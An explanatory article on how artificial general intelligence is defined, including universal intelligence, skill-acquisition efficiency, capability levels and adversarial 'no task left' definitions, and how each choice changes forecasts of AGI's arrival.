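# Adversarial definitions of artificial general intelligence and how they affect forecasts of its arrival

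## What AGI means and why forecasts need a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is competent at a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform within it. *AGI*, a short overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people on the great majority of cognitive tasks, then lists several other definitions. Several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI, and researchers and forecasters have spent years estimating when someone will. Their estimates are hard to compare because a system can qualify under one definition and fall well short under another.

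### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating factories, or AI able to run ordinary ones, could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He observed that people, more than materials or machines, limit how many weapons a country can make, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that would remove that limit. They would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be able to stand in for a person at almost any point in industrial or military work. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do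 jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle without people. The first definition of AGI was therefore already largely about replacing workers.

The phrase did not spread from there but came into use a second time, according to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is "also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to the other options. Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed wrong for a chess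 computer as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers were already using it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented the term as a name for previously unnamed research that aimed directly at engineering general intelligence, unlike most AI research. For years, only a small group used the term. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser describes them as researchers who had persisted through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when scientists could lose their reputations for talking about thinking machines.

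AGI is hard to separate cleanly from narrow AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, tried to sharpen the contrast in its 2013 post *What is AGI?* by imagining a "Kludge AI" that combined the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which MIRI admitted also describes a person fairly well. According to MIRI, the Kludge AI would lack the ability to take on more or less arbitrary problems in unfamiliar surroundings and to apply what it learns in one field to another. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. If generality comes in degrees, a definition of AGI has to specify how much is enough.

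### Timelines and forecasting questions

People who follow AI call a forecast of AGI's arrival a *timeline*. It is usually a probability distribution over years, with a small chance that AGI comes soon, an even chance that it comes by some later year, and a tail that runs on for decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed such forecasts for the research organisation RAND and listed eight definitions of AGI. These include AI that can do most economically valuable work, AI that can automate nearly all AI research, and AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two people who name different years may therefore agree about the technology but be forecasting different events. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, however, because Sarma and colleagues also report that people with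 similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

A forecasting question should describe an event in terms that someone can check afterwards, so that forecasters can be scored on their answers. On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, every question needs *resolution criteria*, the written rules for how and when the site will settle it. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms without fear of pedantry, think through borderline cases, and leave little room for later disputes. It also recommends a test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event took place. Metaculus gives the example of whether an AI will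 "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators" as a question that would be hard to answer even then. "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" has the same problem, because a clairvoyant who could see every machine in 2035 would still need to know which ones count as AGI.

The remedy is an *operational definition*, one stated as a procedure whose outcome decides whether the term applies. MIRI's post collected four, in what it took to be rising order of difficulty:

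1. The Loebner Prize version of the Turing test, in which a program must fool half the judges into taking it for a person during a 30-minute conversation, while also interpreting sound and images.
2. The coffee test, in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee there.
3. The robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.
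4. The employment test, from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in which programs must be able to automate economically important jobs completely.

A clairvoyant could use any of these procedures, but a clear procedure can still measure the wrong thing. MIRI cited chess as a warning. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Machines overtook the best human players in the 1990s without anything like general intelligence.

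Sarma and colleagues see a related problem in forecasts. They argue that criteria concrete enough to check are narrower than the idea they represent and so easier to meet, which means forecasting sites probably give earlier dates than surveys about something broader. This tendency is plausible, but written criteria can also add requirements. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which about 1,900 people have forecast, requires that the system can assemble a model Ferrari when given a suitable robot body. Manifold's market of the same name reprints the Metaculus conditions. Nobody who thinks of AGI as cognitive work would include the Ferrari requirement, and it can only make the forecast date later.

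### What every definition has to settle

Anyone who defines AGI settles at least seven things, whether or not they write them down: which tasks count, which people set the bar, whether the system must match or beat them, on what share of the tasks, at what cost and speed, whether one system must do it all, and who decides. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such things hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine whether a system is judged to be AGI. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, so whoever applies it later has to decide these and can choose the answers that suit them.

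The set of tasks a definition covers matters a great deal. Gubrud included mines and factories, and the coffee test requires a body. METR's working definition covers only non-physical work, though it includes complex projects that last for months. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks et al., 2025) also leaves out physical tasks. It uses the name "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost everything, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

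Definitions also differ in their *reference human*, the person or group whose performance serves as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add their abilities up. This goes a little far as an objection to definitions in general, because an author can pick a reference human, and many do. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, while other definitions use a typical worker or the best expert in each field. The objection does hold against definitions that use "human-level" without specifying a reference human.

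*Pathways to AGI* (2026) sets two company definitions side by side. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has described AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suleyman's definition requires a lower level of performance, since AI only has to match humans, but it covers all tasks rather than most economically valuable work. It is not obvious which definition a real system would meet first. The charter's "most" could also mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and a system good at a few highly paid professions would do much better on the wage measure.

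Surveys of AI researchers often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", but its definition varies. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". In the more recent surveys led by Katja Grace, it means unaided machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. The later definition changes "most" to "every" and "as well as" to "better", and adds cost. A machine that did an accountant's job flawlessly for ten times the accountant's salary could count towards the first definition but would fail the second.

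Cost is easy to forget because early demonstrations tend to be expensive and later ones cheap. Time is easy to forget in two ways, because a definition may set both how long the system can work on a task and how long a task it must be able to handle.

Definitions differ on whether one system must do everything, which is the Kludge AI problem again. The Metaculus question requires a single unified system, integrated enough to explain its own answers or report on its progress with the model car, and excludes a set of specialised programs cobbled together. Economic definitions usually do not require this, because a collection of separate programs that can do most paid work would affect employers in much the same way as a single system.

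Metaculus gives its administrators the power to resolve questions, and its guidelines say that authors should not judge their own. But its general AI question can be settled by a majority vote of the question's author and two experts whom the author picks. Who decides also mattered in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, where much more money was at stake, because some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until OpenAI reached AGI. Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the history of the clause, notes that documents for OpenAI's investors tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. By April 2026 the clause no longer applied. Whether a system counted as AGI could have changed twice in that time with no change in any model. Aguilera Briones rightly notes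 that an author's profiting from a definition does not make it false, but does make it a weaker public standard.

Disputes over when AGI will arrive often involve four kinds of definition. Under an *adversarial definition*, a system is AGI only if people search for tasks that humans can do but it cannot, and can no longer find any. Under a *checklist definition*, AGI is achieved when one system meets every item on a list fixed in advance. An *average-score definition* combines results from many tests into one number, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An *economic threshold* uses a measure of work or money, such as the share of jobs that AI could do or the growth rate of the world economy, instead of test results.

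### Existence, demonstration and recognition

Even with a complete definition, "when will AGI arrive?" can refer to three different dates. The first is when a system with the required capabilities exists, which Sarma and colleagues expect to happen inside the company that builds it, possibly without any outsider knowing. The second is when a test shows that the system has those capabilities, which may be months later, or never if no adequate test is available. The third is when people agree that the system has them, which may be long after the test if critics dispute it, or too early if people accept a claim that no test supports.

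The full title of the Metaculus question asks when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which combines several of these. The question can be settled by a direct demonstration, by a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, even without a demonstration, or by the committee's vote, whichever comes first. In every case, the recorded date is the day the system and its capabilities were first described in public. If a company finishes a qualifying system in January, publishes a paper about it in June, and the committee votes the following March that it qualifies, the recorded date is June. A forecaster who predicted the January completion date is then off by five months, and one who predicted the date of the March vote is off by nine.

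By contrast, under the October 2025 terms of the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, as OpenAI described them, the companies would share revenue until the expert panel verified AGI. The end of revenue sharing therefore depended on when AGI was recognized.

AGI would change daily life later than any of these dates. Sarma and colleagues treat widespread use and measurable effects on jobs or productivity as further stages, each with its own delay. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launching, so the delay for AI may be much shorter. But a computer scientist who expects AGI within a few years and an economist who expects no large effect on employment for another twenty can both be right.

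## Generality across tasks: which tasks, which humans, how well

*Generality* is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level. It is separate from how well the system does any one task, but measuring it requires choosing that level first. A translation program that handles 200 languages well enough for a tourist but only six well enough for a court is very general by the tourist's standard and rather narrow by the court's. Researchers must also choose a set of tasks and a rule for combining the results into one verdict. They have made these choices very differently, and the most ambitious attempt covers every problem that a computer could pose.

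### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of psychologists' definitions into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this form. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

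$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. It also contains the goal, because it determines what earns a reward.
- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so no single environment can swamp the rest.
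- *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce them.
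- 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about one billionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's total score.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

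The formula separates generality from skill. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one environment of small weight and is useless in the rest. A crude program that records what happened after each action and mostly repeats what worked scores higher, because it can learn simple regularities almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. Much of the brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might do better than a person across all computable environments.

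The score also cannot be calculated, because no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter respond that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer a strong definition with imperfect tests that improve over time. The same argument counts against any definition of AGI that consists of a fixed set of tests.

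A bigger difficulty for forecasting is that the weights have little to do with what people care about. A program that fully described a hospital ward or a divorce case would be enormously long, so these environments have practically no weight, and failing at every paid job would barely lower a system's score.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that developers can make a program as skilled as they like at a known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying more training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players who were not champions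 took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. A person who plays that well must have learned the game with a general ability that would also work on other tasks, but we can't infer the same about a machine.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a set of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from the training. With some subscripts removed, his formula is

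$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

*T* is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks the measure covers. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the person using the measure assigns to solving it. *C* is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback the system receives in training. The sum includes only curricula that end with the system able to solve the task, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*), so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

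In the fraction, *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. Roughly, it is the share of a successful solution that cannot be derived from the simplest program that handles the training examples, even with everything the system contained at the start. If that program also works in the test, *GD* is zero and the task earns no credit. *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training. *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system received during training, measured on the same scale.

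Suppose two systems always learn to solve the same task, with *GD* at 0.6 for both. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second starts with priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.9, so its fraction is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. They end up equally skilled, but the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

Chollet accepts that a system which can do a task from the outset will score poorly. That makes sense for a researcher studying learning, but less sense for someone deciding whether AGI has arrived. An employer does not mind whether a machine learned accounting from ten examples or ten million. Learning matters to both, however, when a task is new. If people can keep inventing tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, the system's existing skills will eventually not be enough and it will have to learn. Chollet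 built the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles, on this principle.

### Breadth and performance as separate scales

Both formulas produce a number, but neither sets a threshold above which a system is AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, sets several. It sorts systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general.

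| Level | Performance needed | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | A calculator |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
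| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold |

Morris and colleagues call a system general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general, but AGI does not require them. The system also does not have to be in use, because they judge it by what it could do. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because the systems were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

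Morris and colleagues place Legg's and Mustafa Suleyman's definitions at about the Competent level and the OpenAI charter's nearer to Exceptional. On this reading, one forecaster could have used "AGI" to mean a system that matches the median skilled adult, while another meant one that matches the top 1%.

The grid doesn't define "most," which could mean 51% of tasks or 95%, and it doesn't list the tasks, so neither percentage could be calculated. Aguilera Briones also finds that the grid needs to specify further how percentiles translate into levels, and that no procedure governs changes to the levels or to the choice of tests.

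Two columns, narrow and general, may also be too few. A program that could do all of a hospital's office work would be far broader than a spelling checker but still unable to do most cognitive tasks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five levels of generality instead. Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents* that the levels rise with the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality separately from an agent's autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, so a broad agent may need constant supervision while a narrow one is free to act alone. This seems a fairer description of real systems than two columns, but five levels create more boundaries to argue about.

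Google DeepMind has since moved from levels towards profiles. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to report a system's standing on each. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, which is a reason not to merge the ten results into one score. They also warn that current tests have large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

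The humans used for comparison have also changed. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would include only people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Such a sample suits tests of memory or attention, which everyone uses, but it would be a poor standard for a trade, because a system could outperform 99% of those adults on a test of surgery and still be worse than every surgeon.

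### Tasks sorted by how long people need

Tasks can also be sorted by how much time is allowed for them. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* treating AGI as a continuous scale rather than a threshold. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert is given time *t* for the job.

A one-second AGI has to beat experts at things they do at a glance, such as recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-minute AGI has to answer questions about a short text or video, and a one-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and do most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI has to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can nearly always be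 divided into parts. The time limit applies only to the humans, because Ngo guessed that doing a task at all is usually harder than doing it quickly. He judged the systems of the time to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs.

Ngo chose experts as the comparison because most people have little experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. He also extended the scale to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that would beat all eight billion humans working for a year.

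One reader of the post objected that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only after decades of study. Ngo replied that questions fitted to one expert's past work are an unfair comparison and that the proper task is the long stretch of research itself. Another reader noted that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics takes more than a year, so a system might do every existing profession and still be unable to learn a new one. The first reader also doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard for a machine. Summarising an enormous book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but he expected AI to become able to summarise the book far earlier. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, though he expected the gaps to be smaller than people would otherwise think.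 Human time is therefore a rough guide to difficulty, and a *t*-AGI can still fail at many tasks shorter than *t*, since the definition requires only most of them.

### Ten tasks and three verdicts

The rule for combining results can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose a definition covers ten equally weighted tasks and sets the reference human's score on each at 1. A system scores 1.2 on nine of them and 0.3 on the tenth.

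A hypothetical system scores 1.2 on nine tasks and 0.3 on a tenth, where 1 is human level. Its mean score is (9 × 1.2 + 0.3) / 10 = 1.11, so it passes if the mean must be at least 1. It also passes if it must reach human level on at least 90% of tasks, but it fails if it must do so on every task. Someone could describe any of these three rules as "human-level across ten tasks" and publish it as a definition of AGI.

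Small changes to the example affect the three measures differently:

| Scores | Mean | Share of tasks at 1 or above | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1.2, one at 0.3 | 1.11 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Nine at 2.0, one at 0.3 | 1.83 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Eight at 1.2, two at 0.3 | 1.02 | 80% | 0.3 |
| Nine at 1.2, the weak task split into three at 0.3 | 0.98 | 75% | 0.3 |

In the second row the system gets much better at what it already does well, which raises its mean sharply but leaves its minimum unchanged. In the last row the system is the same as in the first, but its weak task has been split into several. Running a long project, for example, might be listed separately as planning, budgeting and managing staff. The system now fails on the mean and on the share of tasks, though its minimum is still the same. The mean and the share both depend on how someone chose to divide up the work, which is often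 arbitrary.

The choice of rule also changes when a system qualifies. With the tenth task stuck at 0.3, the mean reaches 1 as soon as the other nine scores reach about 1.08. Under the minimum rule, only the tenth score matters once the other nine are above 1. If the tenth score rises by 0.1 a year, the system in the first row will qualify under the minimum rule in seven years, although it already qualifies under the other two.

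Most of the measures above are averages or shares. Legg and Hutter add up weighted scores and Chollet averages over tasks, while Morris and colleagues and Ngo require success on "most" tasks. Measures based on the minimum are rarer. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, by the system's lowest result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must meet the threshold in every family.

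An adversarial definition also judges a system by its lowest score, but nobody lists the tasks beforehand. People search for a task the system fails, and if they find one, the system is not AGI, however well it does on the others. Developers therefore can't know the tasks in advance, as Chollet complained they can in ordinary tests.

The minimum is sensitive to measurement error. If a system is slightly better than the reference human at each of a thousand tasks, and every measurement is a little noisy, its measured score will fall below 1 on some of them by chance. Burnell and colleagues face a similar problem with the maximum. Requiring a system to match the best person in their sample on every faculty would be a stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Anyone who uses a worst-case rule has to retest the apparent failures to find out which ones are real.

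### The argument that humans are not general

If each task is judged against someone who has learned to do it, no human passes the minimum rule either, since even an excellent accountant would fail at surgery. Some critics go further and argue that humanity as a whole is not general, and that "general" is therefore the wrong word for a machine that matches us.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He lists tasks that narrow AI programs already do but that he thinks no unaided person could learn, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. In a later version, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), he adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that, since dogs can smell odours we cannot, it should not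 surprise us if "there are thoughts we cannot think".

Yampolskiy also relates a thought experiment by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a device scrambles the order of the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain. The new order is random but fixed, so the brain would still receive all the same information. LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well, even if the device had been there from infancy, because the connections in the visual cortex are mostly local. A learner that was general in the absolute sense would cope with the scrambled signal.

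Yampolskiy therefore distinguishes human-level AI, which is limited to what humans can do, from AGI, which could learn anything learnable and would already be a superintelligence. Under his definition, AGI would arrive no earlier than human-level AI, and possibly much later.

LeCun also co-wrote the most recent version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Its example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People call him good at chess because they compare him with other people, but he is bad at it compared with an ordinary modern chess program, which is not especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made humans good at what survival required, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are missing.

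They reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, because finite resources make this infeasible, and definitions limited to human tasks, because these contradict the word "general". They apply the second objection to *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the bar at a well-educated adult. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also cover skills humans lack. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks.

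Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems under those limits. I think they have the stronger argument if the question is about actual people.

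That is a weak objection to definitions of AGI, however, because a definition can use the human range as a yardstick without assuming that the range is universal. Chollet had already answered the objection this way. He agrees that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" and distinguishes *generality*, which covers the tasks within human experience, from *universality*, which would cover any task that anyone could tackle in our universe. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which trainers can usefully measure by having people run, swim and do sit-ups, even though the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Any measure of intelligence needs some range of tasks, and he thinks the human range is the only one we can sensibly assess at present.

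The critics use this yardstick too. Superhuman adaptable intelligence must exceed humans at important things that humans can do, so someone testing for it would have to start from a list of human tasks and decide which ones are important. Their objection holds only as a warning about the name "general", because a system that matched people at everything people do could still be hopeless at tasks no human has thought of.

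A comparison with humans also needs to specify the resources allowed, and *The Relativity of AGI* objects that such comparisons set no fixed limit. Yampolskiy's opening example illustrates the problem. He imagines a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913, on the grounds that most people cannot, though most people can with a pencil and a few minutes.

It also matters whether the human range means what one person can do or what all people can do between them. Yampolskiy points out that people cannot combine their abilities in one mind, while one AI system could in principle combine many programs. He suggests that an agent assembled from the narrow programs of 2020 would have outperformed any individual on average across all possible problems. This agent is roughly MIRI's Kludge AI, and it would have failed if it had to match a single ordinary adult on every task. Matching everyone's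 combined abilities is a higher standard still, because the machine would have to be as good as surgeons at surgery, accountants at accounting and Welsh poets at Welsh verse.

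## The adversarial definition: no task left that people can do and the machine cannot

One version of the adversarial definition comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that AGI will have arrived once nobody can "come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) words the definition slightly differently, with AGI arriving when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

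Kamradt's version covers anything humans can do, while the 2024 version covers only what ordinary people find easy, which leaves out surgery and most mathematics. Kamradt's also depends on whether people find tasks that the machine can't do. Taken literally, his wording would make today's best system count as AGI if everyone stopped looking for such tasks. The 2024 version's phrase "simply impossible" describes the system itself, whether or not anyone is looking.

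### An exact statement

To state the definition exactly, someone has to fix three things in advance: the permitted tasks *T*, the reference human *H*, and the conditions under which both human and machine work, such as time, tools and prior information. A system *A* is then AGI if

$$\forall \tau \in T: \quad H \text{ can do } \tau \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ can do } \tau$$

Here τ (tau) is a task. A system is AGI exactly when it can do every permitted task that the reference human can do. A task that the human can do and the system cannot is a *gap*. To find out whether a system has any gaps, developers first stop changing it, and motivated people then search for the tasks it seems most likely to fail.

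"One system can do every task" is a much stronger claim than "for every task, some system can do it", which a company could make true by writing a separate program for each task. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) draws this distinction for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted claims of AGI in September 2026. OpenAI had also announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but a more capable internal model had produced it, so the proof did not show what Astra could do.

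Test conditions alone can determine whether a task counts as one the machine cannot do. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness (the software around a model during a test) that carried forward only the notes the model saved. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

Learning is not part of the formula, but a task's conditions can include it. If people can learn an unfamiliar game within 200 moves and a system needs 20,000, then learning that game within 200 moves is a task that people can do and the system cannot. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If the tasks limit practice, the two ARC Prize definitions are nearly equivalent.

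*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar definition for games. It calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms humans in at least one game, humans outperform it in none, and expert judges never rate its play below average. The second condition has the same form as the formula above. The definition includes judges because a system could hold its own against an ideally rational opponent and still do badly among real people.

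Unlike an average, the formula does not require deciding how much each task counts. *The Relativity of AGI* proves that, for any finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average over all weightings equals its score on its worst task. An adversary choosing the weights would put all the weight on that task. Requiring a good average under every weighting is therefore the same as requiring a good score on every task.

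The same paper rejects worst-case definitions because adding a single adversarially chosen task can lower the result to that task's score, which leaves no degrees of generality. This is true, and it makes the adversarial definition a poor measure of progress. Anyone who wants degrees can also record another measure, such as how long a team of searchers needs to find the first task that people can do and the machine cannot.

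### Why a search can be better evidence than a test

The argument for the definition has four premises:

1. Developers can train a system for any test whose contents they know or can guess.
2. A system trained this way can pass without having the ability that the test was meant to measure.
3. People who choose tasks after the system is finished can look where its training probably did not reach, and each result helps them decide where to look next.
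4. A system that had only trained skills would have gaps, and capable searchers would probably find one.

If all four are true, surviving a serious search is better evidence of generality than passing a fixed test.

There is good evidence for the first premise. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the test's public training set. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not tell how much it had helped. To limit the problem, ARC Prize reports top scores only on tasks it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Hidden tasks stop a developer from memorising answers, but if they have the same format as the public ones, the developer can still prepare for that kind of puzzle.

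On the second premise, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to satisfying a definition based on breadth without having whatever the definition was meant to capture. This is a problem when the skills cover little beyond the test. If the tasks really covered everything people do, a collection with no gaps would be as useful as a general mind.

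ARC Prize's response to o3 shows how people looking for tasks that machines can't do adapt. Even with a great deal of computing power, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, although people found those tasks straightforward. ARC Prize published examples and asked readers what the failures had in common and how to make new tasks harder for o3. Early results suggested that the next version of the test could cut o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person with no training would still score above 95%.

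The fourth premise is the weakest, because searchers can all miss the same thing. A team of programmers may try hundreds of clever logic puzzles and never ask the system to tell from a recorded phone call which of two sisters is angry.

Surviving a search is stronger evidence of generality when the search is good at exposing narrow systems. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general. If a general system would pass a fixed test 95% of the time and a narrow but well-trained one 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to about 21%. If a general system would survive a good search 80% of the time, allowing for mistakes by the judges, and a narrow one only 5% of the time, survival raises the estimate to 80%. A careless search that narrow systems nearly always survive would be no more informative than the fixed test.

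### One failure refutes, no number of passes proves

A machine meets this definition only if it can do every permitted task that people can do, so one genuine gap is enough to show that it falls short. Success on a million tasks doesn't prove that the machine qualifies, because it might fail the next one. People can also keep inventing tasks, so those searching for gaps can never check them all.

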